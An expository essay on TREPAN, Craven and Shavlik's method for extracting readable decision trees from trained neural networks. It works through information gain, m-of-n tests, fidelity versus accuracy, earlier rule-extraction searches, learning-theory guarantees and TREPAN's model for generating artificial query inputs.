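# TREPAN and the use of synthetic queries in extracting decision trees from neural networks

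## Decision trees, trained networks and the measure of fidelity

TREPAN is an algorithm that takes a trained neural network and produces a single decision tree that imitates it, so that a person can read the tree in place of the network. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced it in a 1996 conference paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, two years after their rule-learning method based on a similar idea. The fullest account is Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). TREPAN's inputs are the network, its training examples and a few settings, such as the maximum tree size. The name alludes to the surgical boring of holes in skulls, but Craven also expands it as "Trees parroting networks".

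Ordinary tree-growing programs work from a fixed set of examples, but where real examples run short, TREPAN generates artificial ones and uses the network to classify them.

### Classifiers and how a tree grows

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns one class from a fixed set. In the heart-disease data from Craven's experiments, for instance, each of the 303 patients is described by 13 features, eight discrete and five continuous, and the two classes are disease and no disease.

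A neural network computes such a function through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the total through an S-shaped curve. Craven's heart-disease networks had 267 weights and biases on average. Each of these numbers is easy to understand alone, but the whole network is hard to understand because there are so many of them and the effect of one feature on the output usually depends on the values of the others. People use networks anyway because they sometimes predict better. On the heart data, Craven's networks classified 84.5% of unseen patients correctly, compared with 74.6% for trees grown by C4.5, a standard program.

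A decision tree computes the same kind of function in a form that people can follow. Each internal node holds a test ("cholesterol above 200?"), each branch from it represents one outcome, and each leaf has a class label. The tree classifies a patient by following the test outcomes from the topmost node, the root, down to a leaf.

Finding the best tree for a set of examples is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", according to *Decision Trees* in the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library, so no known fast method is guaranteed to find it. Programs therefore grow trees greedily. They choose the test that looks best for the current examples, divide the examples by its outcomes, and repeat this on each part without reconsidering earlier choices.

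The usual measure of "looks best" is information gain, which Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explained with a toy problem. Let S be the examples at a node and p_j the share of them in class j. The information needed to identify an example's class, in bits, is

info(S) = − Σ p_j log₂ p_j

This is zero when all the examples share a class and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of one bit at a fifty-fifty mix. A test T divides S into parts S_1, S_2 and so on, and its gain is the drop in information needed, with each part weighted by its size:

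gain(T) = info(S) − Σ (|S_i| / |S|) info(S_i)

Quinlan's problem has 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some unnamed activity and five unsuitable. Before any test, info(S) = −(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940 bits. Testing the weather outlook divides the mornings like this:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Information still needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
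| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The weighted average is (5/14)(0.971) + (4/14)(0) + (5/14)(0.971) = 0.694 bits, so the gain for outlook is 0.246. Humidity gains 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. Outlook has the largest gain, so it becomes the root. The overcast branch needs no further test. Humidity separates the classes perfectly on the sunny mornings and wind does so on the rainy ones, which completes the tree.

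For a continuous feature, the program considers tests against thresholds set according to the values in the examples. By default, C4.5 uses the gain ratio, a variant of information gain that corrects its bias towards tests with many outcomes.

### Tests that count conditions

Quinlan's tree looks at one feature per node. That is awkward for a rule of the form "any two of these three symptoms", which an ordinary tree has to spell out case by case. TREPAN's nodes can instead hold an m-of-n test, which an example passes when at least m of its n listed conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik give the example 2-of-{a, not b, c}, where a, b and c are true-or-false features. Written out as a Boolean formula it is

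(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)

An example with a, b and c all true passes, since two of the three conditions hold (a and c). If c is false instead, the example fails. A tree restricted to one feature per node needs five internal nodes to replace this single test. M-of-n tests also include "or" (1-of-n) and "and" (n-of-n). A condition may also be a threshold on a continuous feature, such as x > 0.5.

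Using fewer nodes makes each one harder to read, so counting nodes alone can make a tree seem simpler than it is. On one of Craven's DNA problems (recognising promoters, the stretches that mark where a gene's transcription begins), the trees averaged 11.7 internal nodes but 105.5 listed conditions, about nine per node. A person probably wouldn't find nine conditions and a threshold count easy to grasp. Craven counted both nodes and conditions for this reason, and conceded that comprehensibility is hard to measure.

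### Reading the weights or submitting inputs

There are two broad ways to get a readable description out of a network, and they differ in what they need access to. One kind of method reads the weights. Craven illustrates it with a network of a single output unit and five true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0, which returns "yes" exactly when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. The sum is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and x₃ and x₄ can only add to it. This proves that the rule "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then yes" holds for every input it covers. Extracting rules from the weights is much harder when a network has hidden layers. Many methods describe each unit separately and then combine the descriptions, which requires treating every unit as either on or off, although units in trained networks often use the values in between. Searching for rules directly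 from inputs to outputs avoids that assumption, but n true-or-false features allow 3ⁿ possible "and" rules, since each feature can appear, appear negated or be absent. For 20 features, that is about 3.5 billion rules.

The other kind of method only queries the network, submitting complete inputs and receiving a class for each. A model used this way is called an oracle, and each submission is called a membership query. TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle, so it places no requirements on the network's architecture or training. Craven and Shavlik point out that the oracle need not be a neural network. It could also be a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up similar stored examples.

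*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave the field its standard terms for types of rule extraction. As Zhou (2004) summarises them in *Rule Extraction*, decompositional methods extract rules from individual units, pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and map inputs directly to outputs, and eclectic methods combine the two. TREPAN counts as pedagogical, but not all methods given that label rely only on queries. Zhou also applies it to Thrun's method in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, which tests a proposed rule by using the network's weights to calculate the range of values each unit could take if the rule's conditions held.

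A method that reads the network's weights can sometimes prove a statement about a whole region of inputs, as in the five-input example. A query-only method cannot do this, because each membership query returns the class of a single point. It can only estimate how the network classifies a region from the points it has tried.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Since the extracted tree is supposed to imitate the network, the natural score for it is fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the tree and the network give the same class. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true class. An invented example with five patients shows how much fidelity and accuracy can differ.

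| Patient | True class | Network | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | disease | disease |
| 2 | disease | no disease | no disease |
| 3 | no disease | no disease | no disease |
| 4 | no disease | disease | disease |
| 5 | no disease | no disease | disease |

The tree agrees with the network on four patients out of five, so its fidelity is 80%. Its accuracy is only 40%, because it reproduces both of the network's mistakes (patients 2 and 4) and adds one of its own. The tree is less accurate at diagnosis than a coin toss, but it describes the network fairly well, and a doctor who read it could discover what the network gets wrong.

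If the tree instead gave the true class for patient 2, its accuracy would rise to 60% and its fidelity would fall to 60%. When the network misclassifies an input, a tree cannot match both the network and the true class. Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. Fidelity still limits how much the tree's accuracy can differ from the network's. The difference is at most the share of inputs on which they disagree, so at 100% fidelity the accuracies are identical.

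Zhou argues that the choice between fidelity and accuracy depends on the purpose of the extraction. Someone who uses the network only to get an accurate, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to know how the network behaves should ignore accuracy. The latter should even be wary of a tree that is more accurate than its network, because the two must behave differently. TREPAN's stated purpose is to describe the network, although Craven and Shavlik also promoted the accuracy of their trees.

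The definition includes the words "from a stated distribution" because fidelity depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Suppose a tree and a network agree on every patient aged 30 or over and disagree on every younger one. Their fidelity is 98% at a clinic where 2% of patients are under 30, but 40% at a student health centre where 60% are, even though the tree and the network are the same in both places. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete unless the distribution is stated with it.

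Craven measured fidelity on test examples that were not used in the extraction, because they yield an unbiased estimate and come from the real distribution, so each kind of input counts as often as it actually occurs. The resulting score therefore carries little information about combinations of features that are rare or absent in that distribution, where the tree might disagree with the network completely without affecting it.

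### Running out of examples

Each split in a greedily grown tree divides the examples, so decisions further down are based on fewer of them. Even Quinlan's tiny tree has leaves based on two examples. This weakness becomes serious when the aim is to copy a complicated function.

The heart data set is so small that few patients reach the lower nodes of a tree. Craven used ten-fold cross-validation, which sets aside a different tenth of the data in each of ten runs, and he held back a further tenth of the remainder for choosing the final tree. That leaves about 245 of the 303 patients for growing it. He allowed trees of up to 31 internal nodes, the size of a complete two-way tree of depth five, which has 32 leaves. If every split were even, the number of patients at a node would fall from 245 at the root to about 123, 61, 31, 15 and 8. Real splits are uneven, so some leaves would get fewer still.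 According to the scikit-learn documentation, each extra level of depth doubles the number of examples needed to fill the tree, and keeping 245 patients at each of 32 leaves would take 7,840.

Eight examples are too few for choosing a leaf's label or a test reliably. Suppose the network assigns "disease" to 60% of the inputs that could reach some leaf, which makes "disease" the label with higher fidelity there. A random sample of eight will have a majority for the wrong class about 17% of the time and a tie another 23%. With a thousand examples, a wrong majority would practically never happen. Choosing a test is riskier than choosing a label, because the program searches many candidates and keeps the one that looks best. A random two-valued feature has a 1 in 128 chance of perfectly separating the classes of eight examples. Among 64 such features, there is about a two in five chance that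 at least one will.

When few examples reach a node, a program that learns from patient records can do little except stop early or prune. A program that learns from a network can use artificial patients as well, because the true diagnosis isn't needed, only the class the network assigns, which takes little computation. Craven's algorithm therefore adds artificial examples, which he calls query instances, until the node has a set minimum number of examples.

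Choosing which inputs to submit is harder. Most problems have too many possible inputs to submit them all. The promoter data have 57 features, each a position in a DNA sequence with four possible letters, which makes 4⁵⁷ or roughly 2 × 10³⁴ inputs. A continuous feature makes the number infinite. One could draw inputs uniformly, so that every permitted combination of values is equally likely. Craven considered this reasonable if the goal is a tree that is equally faithful everywhere. But he expected that for many networks no small tree could achieve this, and he preferred to use a limited number of nodes to match the network where real inputs occur. This requires an estimate of how the real inputs are distributed.

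The simplest estimate takes each feature separately. A feature's marginal distribution is its distribution ignoring all other features, and for a discrete feature it can be estimated by counting how often each value appears. Marginals are easy to estimate even from 245 patients, and TREPAN's default model starts from them, but they omit any dependence between features. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are children and 30% are retired, with no overlap. If the two features are drawn independently from their marginals, 6% of the artificial patients will be retired children. The network assigns each of them a class, as it does for any input, and TREPAN uses those classes to help choose the tests in the tree.

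## Treating rule extraction as a learning problem

TREPAN grew out of an earlier program that extracted rules. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) proposed that a program could learn a description of a network from examples and queries, much as it would learn any other concept. Many extraction programs of the time instead searched through possible rules and tested them one by one.

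### Searching through possible rules

A search typically starts from the most general rule, which has no conditions, and works towards rules with more conditions until it has found all or most of the broadest valid ones. Each extra true-or-false feature triples the number of possible "and" rules, so an exhaustive search soon becomes hopeless. As Craven recounts, Saito and Nakano's program of 1988, one of the first, therefore put a ceiling on the number of conditions. With n features and at most k conditions, the number of candidates is

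Σ C(n, i) 2ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n features, and 2ⁱ is the number of ways to require each chosen feature to be true or false. For DNA positions, which can hold any of four letters, 4ⁱ replaces 2ⁱ.

| Most conditions allowed | 20 true-or-false features | 57 DNA positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,921 | 1.9 million |
| 5 | 583,569 | 4.4 billion |
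| No ceiling | 3.5 billion | 7 × 10³⁹ |

A low limit on the number of conditions per rule makes the search feasible, but the program then misses every rule that needs more conditions. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, faced this tradeoff on a molecular biology problem, where even the lowest safe limit could have required considering more than 100,000 sets of conditions. They limited the number of rules instead in their version of the search, and still ended up with about 300 rules per problem.

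Working on one unit at a time makes the search smaller. If a unit's inputs are never negative, a positive weight can only push the unit towards "on" and a negative weight can only push it towards "off". A rule for when the unit is on therefore needs each input in only one form, either as it stands or negated. This reduces the number of possible rules for n inputs from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. For 20 inputs that is about a million, which is manageable, but the number doubles with each additional input.

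Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, avoids most of this search by treating similar weights as interchangeable. It groups the weights entering each unit, replaces each weight with its group's average and discards groups that don't affect whether the unit is on. It then retrains the biases, translates each unit into a rule and simplifies the rule where it can. Suppose B, C and D have equal weights and E has the same weight with a minus sign. The search would return four "and" rules where MofN can return one, "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A". But the method depends on the weights falling into groups. The weights in Towell and Shavlik's networks did so because the networks had been built from existing rules before training.

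### Testing a rule

Each candidate rule also has to be tested, which is hard because a single rule can cover many inputs. With 20 binary features, the rule "if x₁ and not x₂, then yes" covers 262,144 inputs, and it is valid only if the network returns "yes" for all of them.

Saito and Nakano tested each rule on two inputs. Their program first turned on the features that the rule required to be true and turned off all the others, and the network had to return the rule's class. It then also turned on the features that the rule required to be false, and the network had to return a different class. Craven points out that this test can accept a wrong rule when the program limits the number of negated conditions. Suppose the network returns "yes" only if x₁ is true and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all false. The rule "if x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃, then yes" passes on both inputs, but it is wrong whenever its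 conditions are met and x₄ is true.

A method by Gallant (1993) never accepts an invalid rule. It fixes the features that the rule mentions, lets the others take any permitted value, and calculates each unit's possible range of values, layer by layer. If the output's whole range is on the right side of the threshold, the rule must hold. But the method can reject valid rules, because it treats hidden units as if they varied independently. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit equal to x and another equal to 1 − x, where x is either 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the network always outputs "yes". But each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the method treats a sum of 0 as possible. It would reject the valid rule "always yes" and accept only two needlessly narrow ones, "if x, then yes" and "if not x, then yes".

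Thrun's method uses linear programming to tighten these ranges, passing constraints backwards as well as forwards through the network. It confirms some rules that Gallant's method cannot and can also test m-of-n rules, but it still treats the hidden units within a layer as independent.

All these tests are ways of answering a subset query. Dana Angluin described several types of query in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), where one of her examples is the set of all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. A learner can use a membership query to check whether a single pair of hands belongs to this set, and a subset query to check whether every pair in a collection does. For the collection of all pairs in which the first hand holds four aces, the answer is "no", because a straight flush beats four aces.

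### Growing rules from examples

The 1994 method uses subset queries too, but starts from examples instead of a list of candidate rules. To extract "and" rules, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take an input from the training set, or sample a new one, and find the class the network gives it.
2. If a rule already extracted for that class covers the input, go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, write the input out as a rule with one condition for every feature.
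4. Drop one condition and use a subset query to check whether the network gives the same class to everything the shortened rule covers. If so, leave the condition out permanently. If not, restore it. Do this for each condition in turn.
5. Add the result to the rules for that class and return to step 1, until some stopping criterion is met (for instance, a long run of inputs that produce no new rule).

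The five-input network from the previous section, which returns "yes" when 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0, is simple enough to work through by hand. Take the input in which x₁, x₂ and x₄ are true and x₃ and x₅ are false. The total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the class is "yes" and the starting rule is "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃ and x₄ and not x₅". For a network this small, the lowest total that a shortened rule allows settles each subset query:

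| Condition dropped | Lowest possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 − 9 = −5 | Restore it |
| x₂ | 6 − 9 = −3 | Restore it |
| not x₃ | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | Leave it out |
| x₄ | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | Leave it out |
| not x₅ | 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 | Restore it |

The remaining rule is "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then yes", one of the three broadest valid rules for this network. Finding it took five subset queries, whereas there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. In general, each new rule requires one subset query per feature. The order of the attempts can matter when an input falls under several broad rules, because dropping one condition may make another necessary.

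Craven and Shavlik also gave an algorithm for m-of-n rules. An "and" rule with n conditions is an n-of-n rule, so it can be generalised by adding conditions to the list without raising the number that must hold. In Towell and Shavlik's example, adding "not E" to "3 of {B, C, D}" gives "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", which covers everything the old rule did and more. The algorithm can check the longer list with a subset query, just as it checks a shortened "and" rule. The same step fails on the five-input network. Adding x₃ to "3 of {x₁, x₂, not x₅}" would let x₂, x₃ and not x₅ suffice without x₁, but their total is 4 + 4 − 9 = −1.

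In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik found the method more efficient than conventional search, but rules that are found efficiently can still be too numerous to read. For example, if a network returns "yes" whenever at least five of ten features are true, a complete description in "and" rules needs 252 rules, one for each choice of five features. Craven later cited the 1994 paper itself among the evidence that "and" rules for networks are often very large and hard to understand.

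The subset queries are also a problem, because no fast method is likely to answer them exactly for every network with hidden layers. A layer of on-off units can check each clause of a logical formula, and an output unit can check that all the clauses hold. Determining whether this network returns "no" for every input would then settle whether the formula can ever be true, which is an NP-complete problem. In practice, one uses a cautious test such as Thrun's, which sometimes fails to confirm a valid rule and so leaves the extracted rules narrower than necessary.

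### Why TREPAN changed to trees and membership queries

TREPAN still learned from the network but replaced both the rules and the subset queries. Craven justified the new design by arguing that existing extraction methods worked only for certain kinds of network or handled large problems poorly.

Membership queries address the first of these. Unlike subset queries, they can be answered without the network's weights or any knowledge of how its units behave, so TREPAN can even describe an ensemble, in which several models combine their predictions.

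However, TREPAN can no longer prove anything about a region. Suppose it samples 59 inputs from a region and the network returns "yes" for all of them. If the true share of "yes" were below 95%, this would happen less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049), so the region is probably almost all "yes". But if 1% of the region were "no", 59 samples would miss it more than half the time. Exceptions can be even rarer in poker, where among random deals that give the first hand four aces, the second hand holds a straight flush only about once in 50,000.

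Trees help with coverage and size. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so even a tree with a single test assigns a class to every input. A rule set that stops growing early leaves some inputs uncovered, which then need a default class. Craven complained that none of the earlier methods he reviewed let the user trade fidelity for simplicity in a controlled way. With a tree, the user can limit the number of nodes, accepting some loss of fidelity to get a tree small enough to read. Control over size seems to me the stronger argument for trees, since a default class is easy to add but a list of several hundred rules is hard to shorten.

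The view of extraction as learning has outlasted both programs. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) describes an algorithm called LRN that treats a trained network as a teacher and queries it to produce rules such as "if horse and wings, then pegasus".

### What learning theory promises

If extraction is learning, theorems about learning should apply to it. The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It involves a target function f, a distribution D over inputs and two tolerances, ε and δ. The learner receives inputs drawn from D along with their classes under f, and must produce a function h that satisfies

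Pr(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

with probability at least 1 − δ. It must manage this for every f in some stated class and for every D, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ. When f is the network, the probability of disagreement is one minus the fidelity under D. Setting ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 thus demands a 99% chance of at least 95% fidelity.

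*Learning Decision Trees from Random Examples* (Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989) gave an early positive result for trees. It showed that decision trees of any fixed rank can be PAC-learned from random examples in polynomial time. Rank measures how bushy a tree is. A leaf has rank 0, and a node takes the higher of its two branches' ranks, or that rank plus one if the two are equal. A long chain of tests with a leaf hanging off each has rank 1 however long it is, while a complete tree of depth five has rank 5. The exponent of the polynomial grows with the rank, so the guarantee is of little use for bushy trees.

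Membership queries remove the dependence on rank. *Exact Learning Boolean Functions via the Monotone Theory* (Nader Bshouty, 1995) gives an algorithm that learns any decision tree over true-or-false features in time polynomial in the tree's size. The algorithm also uses equivalence queries, which submit a complete hypothesis and return an input on which the hypothesis is wrong, if there is one. A network cannot answer equivalence queries directly, but for PAC learning it is enough to compare the hypothesis with the network on sufficiently many random inputs. The drawback for extraction is that the algorithm outputs a layered logical formula instead of a tree, and the formula may not be readable.

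Later work explains why readable output is hard to guarantee. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time learner can always find an accurate tree as small as the target for every distribution, even with membership queries. The problem is easier when all inputs are equally likely, and for that case *Properly Learning Decision Trees in Almost Polynomial Time* (Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan, 2021) gives a query algorithm that outputs a tree. Craven, however, decided against sampling inputs uniformly.

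A more basic mismatch is that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's result and Bshouty's both assume the target is itself a reasonably small tree, which a trained network generally isn't. Agnostic PAC learning drops this assumption and asks only for a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in some class. Auer, Holte and Maass (1995), in *Theory and Applications of Agnostic PAC-Learning with Small Decision Trees*, achieved this for trees with at most two levels of tests. The guarantee is only as useful as the best such tree is accurate. If the best two-level tree has 70% fidelity to the network, a tree within five points of it may have only 65%.

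None of these guarantees apply to TREPAN, because it grows deeper trees greedily. Greedy growth can fail on simple targets. If the network returns "yes" when exactly one of two features, a and b, is true, and both are random and independent, testing either feature alone leaves an even mix of classes in both branches. The information gain is therefore zero, even though a tree with three tests would copy the network perfectly.

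Even a learner with a guarantee would need many inputs from the right distribution. With 20 true-or-false features, there are at most 20³ × 2⁴ = 128,000 two-level trees (three choices of test and four leaf labels). A standard bound says that about 12,400 random inputs are enough to pick one within five percentage points of the best, with 95% confidence. A network could easily label that many, but the heart-disease experiments had only about 245 patients for growing each tree, so nearly all the inputs would have to be artificial. The guarantee would then hold for the distribution that generated them.

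How much this matters depends on which inputs the tree and the network disagree on. In the hospital example, 20% of patients are children, 30% are retired and nobody is both. Drawing the two features independently makes 14% of the artificial patients children who are not retired, compared with 20% of the real ones. A tree that disagrees with the network on exactly those patients has a fidelity of 86% on the artificial patients but 80% on the real ones, so a guarantee of 86% would not hold for the hospital.

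Unlabelled real inputs avoid the problem if they come from the same source as the inputs of interest, because the network can label them. Craven mentions uncharacterised DNA sequences and saved sensor readings from a robot. For some control problems, a good simulator could also generate realistic inputs. When none of these is available, TREPAN has to estimate the distribution from its training examples.

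## Modelling the inputs at a node and drawing queries from the model

TREPAN's instance model estimates how real inputs are distributed, describing each feature separately. Most of the inputs that shape the tree come from this model. In his thesis, Craven set the minimum sample at 10,000 inputs per node, up from the 1,000 that he and Shavlik had used in the conference paper. With the higher minimum, TREPAN adds about 9,755 query instances to the roughly 245 heart patients at the root, and 9,992 at a node that only eight patients reach.

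### One distribution per feature

For a discrete feature, the model stores the observed frequency of each value. If 98 of the 245 patients have a normal ECG, "normal" gets a probability of 98/245 = 0.4. A program can draw from this distribution by picking a training example at random and copying its value. It has to pick at random again for each feature, because copying several values from one patient would preserve the links between features, which this model leaves out. A value that no training example has gets probability zero, so it never appears in a query.

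For a continuous feature, copying would only ever return values that some patient already has. TREPAN instead uses a kernel density estimate, which centres a narrow bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves. If the m training examples have the values μ₁ to μₘ, the density at x is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ (1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−(x − μⱼ)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/√m

Craven cites John and Langley's *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers* (1995, reposted in 2013), which uses the same kernel and the same rule for its width σ. The formula above is the standard one. The thesis appears to print the exponent as −((x − μⱼ)/(2σ))², which would make the area under the curve √2 instead of 1.

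A program can draw a value without evaluating the density. It picks a training example at random and adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to that example's value.

A single bell curve would be simpler but would misrepresent a feature with two clusters. If half the patients are about 30 and half are about 70, the curve peaks at about 50, where there are hardly any patients. John and Langley compared kernel estimates with single bell curves in a simple probabilistic classifier on 11 data sets. The kernel version was significantly more accurate on five and significantly less accurate on two.

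Tests higher in the tree may limit the range of a continuous feature. At a node for patients with cholesterol above 200, for example, every query must also have a value above 200. TREPAN adapts a standard sampling method to ensure this. A simple way is to discard any value outside the range and start again with a new training example and new noise. Redrawing only the noise would be a mistake, because a patient with a cholesterol of 190 would then add a cluster of values just above 200, as many as a patient with 240 contributes. Anyone who wants to reproduce the original program exactly can consult its source code, which the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2000) distributed in Unix and Windows versions.

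### The width of the kernel

The width depends only on the number of examples, not on the units of the feature. For 245 patients it is 0.064. If the hospital records cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, with typical values around 200, noise of this size changes almost nothing, so the values drawn from the model are practically copies of the observed ones. In grams per litre, typical values are around 2, and noise of 0.064 is equivalent to 6.4 milligrams per decilitre, which is a hundred times larger relative to the data.

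John and Langley note that every rule of thumb for the width assumes something about the shape of the density. This rule makes sense only if the continuous features have similar scales, for example from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6% of the range with 245 examples and 35% with eight. The density is therefore very smooth when data are scarce, which Craven presents as a property of the method.

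Wide kernels also assign probability to impossible values. If a feature can't be negative and a patient has the value zero, half of that patient's bell curve lies below zero. A program should discard any impossible values it draws, and it should treat a small whole-number count as a discrete feature to avoid queries about patients with 1.4 blocked vessels.

A kernel can also be so narrow that the density follows quirks in how the data were recorded. John and Langley found such a quirk in the Cleveland heart-disease data that Craven also used. Doctors had often rounded blood pressure to the nearest ten, which produced peaks at 120, 130 and 140, and the kernel density followed them. The kernel classifier was right on 80.0% of patients, compared with 83.3% for the version with a single bell curve. Without blood pressure, both reached 84.66%. The quirk is probably harmless for TREPAN, because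 a query with a blood pressure of 130 looks like a real record and TREPAN doesn't use the density to estimate anyone's chance of disease.

As the number of examples grows, the estimate converges on the feature's true marginal distribution, because the kernels become narrower while the number of examples within each kernel's width still increases. This convergence is little assurance that an estimate from 245 examples is accurate. John and Langley expected a width adapted to the data to do better and suggested choosing it by cross-validation. A programmer could use cross-validation in TREPAN too, without changing any other part of the algorithm.

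### When a node gets its own model

Craven and Shavlik described one set of marginals for the whole tree. Craven's thesis adds local models, which are marginals estimated only from the training examples that reach a given node. Local models can partly capture the dependencies between features that a single set of marginals misses. For example, if children are never retired, the share of retired patients will be zero at a node that only children reach.

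The drawback is that a local estimate uses less data. A value with a true frequency of 10% has a 43% chance of being absent from eight randomly chosen patients, and the local model would then never generate it. TREPAN therefore adopts a local model only if there is statistical evidence that the distribution has changed. When it creates a node, it does the following:

1. Compute new marginals from the real training examples at the node. Query instances play no part in this.
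2. Find the nearest ancestor that has its own model, and compare its training examples with the node's on each feature that no test on the path constrains.
3. Divide the overall significance level, which Craven set at 0.10, by the number of features compared. This is the Bonferroni correction.
4. If any feature differs significantly at the corrected level, use the new marginals for all features. Otherwise use the ancestor's model.

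For a discrete feature, the comparison is a chi-squared test. Suppose A is the set of m_A examples at the node and B the set of m_B examples at the ancestor, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the numbers in each that have the feature's i-th value. The statistic is

χ² = Σ (√(m_B/m_A) aᵢ − √(m_A/m_B) bᵢ)² / (aᵢ + bᵢ)

Craven compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as the feature has values.

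For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let D be the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where a cumulative distribution gives the share of examples at or below each value. With m_e = m_A m_B / (m_A + m_B), the test computes

λ = (√m_e + 0.12 + 0.11/√m_e) D

and then the approximate probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, which is

Q(λ) = 2 Σ (−1)ʲ⁻¹ exp(−2j²λ²), summed over j = 1, 2, 3 and so on

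The difference is significant if Q is below the corrected level.

The correction is needed because each extra feature adds another chance of a false positive. If 13 independent comparisons each ran at the 0.10 level, at least one would be significant about 75% of the time even if nothing had changed. Dividing 0.10 by 13 sets the level for each comparison at about 0.008. Further down the tree, the level rises slightly as features on the path drop out of the comparison. For the 57 DNA positions in the promoter data, the level starts at about 0.002.

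At these levels a small node usually keeps its ancestor's model. Suppose 240 patients reach the ancestor, exactly half of them male, and eight reach the node, all male. The statistic is 7.75, below the threshold of about 9.7 at a level of 0.10/13, so TREPAN keeps the ancestor's model and half of the 9,992 query instances at this node are female. It would take 11 patients, all male, to pass the threshold. On a continuous feature such as age, with eight patients at the node, the gap must be about 0.57 to pass, as it would be if all eight were older than 57% of the patients at the ancestor.

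The comparison is even more cautious than its nominal significance level suggests, for two reasons. First, Craven used one more degree of freedom than the usual chi-squared test for comparing two groups. With the usual number, the threshold would be about 7.1, and the eight male patients would get their own model. Second, the tests assume two separate groups, but the node's examples are a subset of the ancestor's. If half of the ancestor's examples reach the node, chance differences between the two have only a third of the variance that the test assumes.

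Some caution is reasonable when the alternative is a distribution based on eight patients. I find it harder to justify changing every feature's distribution at once. If one feature differs strongly, TREPAN replaces the marginals of all the others too, even if they haven't changed and the ancestor's larger sample would describe them better.

### Features that depend on each other

If ten true-or-false features are always equal and each is true half the time, only two inputs can occur, one with every feature true and one with every feature false. TREPAN's marginals are correct for all ten features, but drawing them independently makes all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations equally likely. Only about 0.2% of the query instances (2 in 1,024) are therefore possible inputs. The network also assigns classes to the impossible ones.

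Those classes can change which test looks best. Suppose the network returns "yes" when at least six of the ten features are true. On the two possible inputs, any one feature separates the classes perfectly and gives an information gain of one bit. On the independent draws, the same test gains only about 0.05 bits, because the other nine features usually decide the outcome. A test that counts all ten features would look much better. In this example, a tree with that test would still agree with the network on every possible input, but it would be needlessly complicated.

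Splitting on a single feature solves the problem if enough training examples reach the new nodes. Suppose there are 240 examples, and the root tests whether the first feature is true. In the 120 examples that pass, the other nine features are also true. The chi-squared statistic for each of them is 90, far above the threshold of about 9, so TREPAN adopts a local model. This model gives each feature a 100% probability of being true, so every query instance at the node is a possible input. The other branch works the same way. However, the choice of split still depends on the flawed sample at the root.

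If tests on other features had left only eight examples at the node, the statistic would be 7.75, as in the example of the eight male patients. TREPAN would keep the ancestor's model and continue to generate impossible inputs.

Splitting also doesn't help the model capture dependencies among features that the tree hasn't tested. Suppose the ten features form two independent groups of five, and the features within each group are always equal. Only four inputs are possible, and 0.4% of independent draws match one of them. After TREPAN splits on a feature from one group and switches to a local model, the features in that group always agree, but those in the other group agree only 2/32 of the time, so about 94% of the query instances are still impossible. TREPAN fixes this only if it also splits on a feature from the other group, but it chooses splits to separate the network's classes, not to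 improve the instance model.

The comparison can miss a relationship among three features. Suppose a and b are independent and each is true half the time, while c is true exactly when one of them is true and the other is false. Among examples where a is true, b and c are each still true half the time. Because these marginals haven't changed, the comparison doesn't lead TREPAN to adopt a local model, even though c is now always the opposite of b, and half of the query instances at this node are impossible. The marginal of c changes only after a further split on b.

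An easier case is the earlier hospital example, where 20% of patients are children, 30% are retired and none are both. About 49 of 245 patients are children. After a split on childhood, the statistic for retirement is about 19.6, so TREPAN will detect that children are not retired. But if the tree never tests either feature, TREPAN can keep generating queries that describe retired children throughout the tree.

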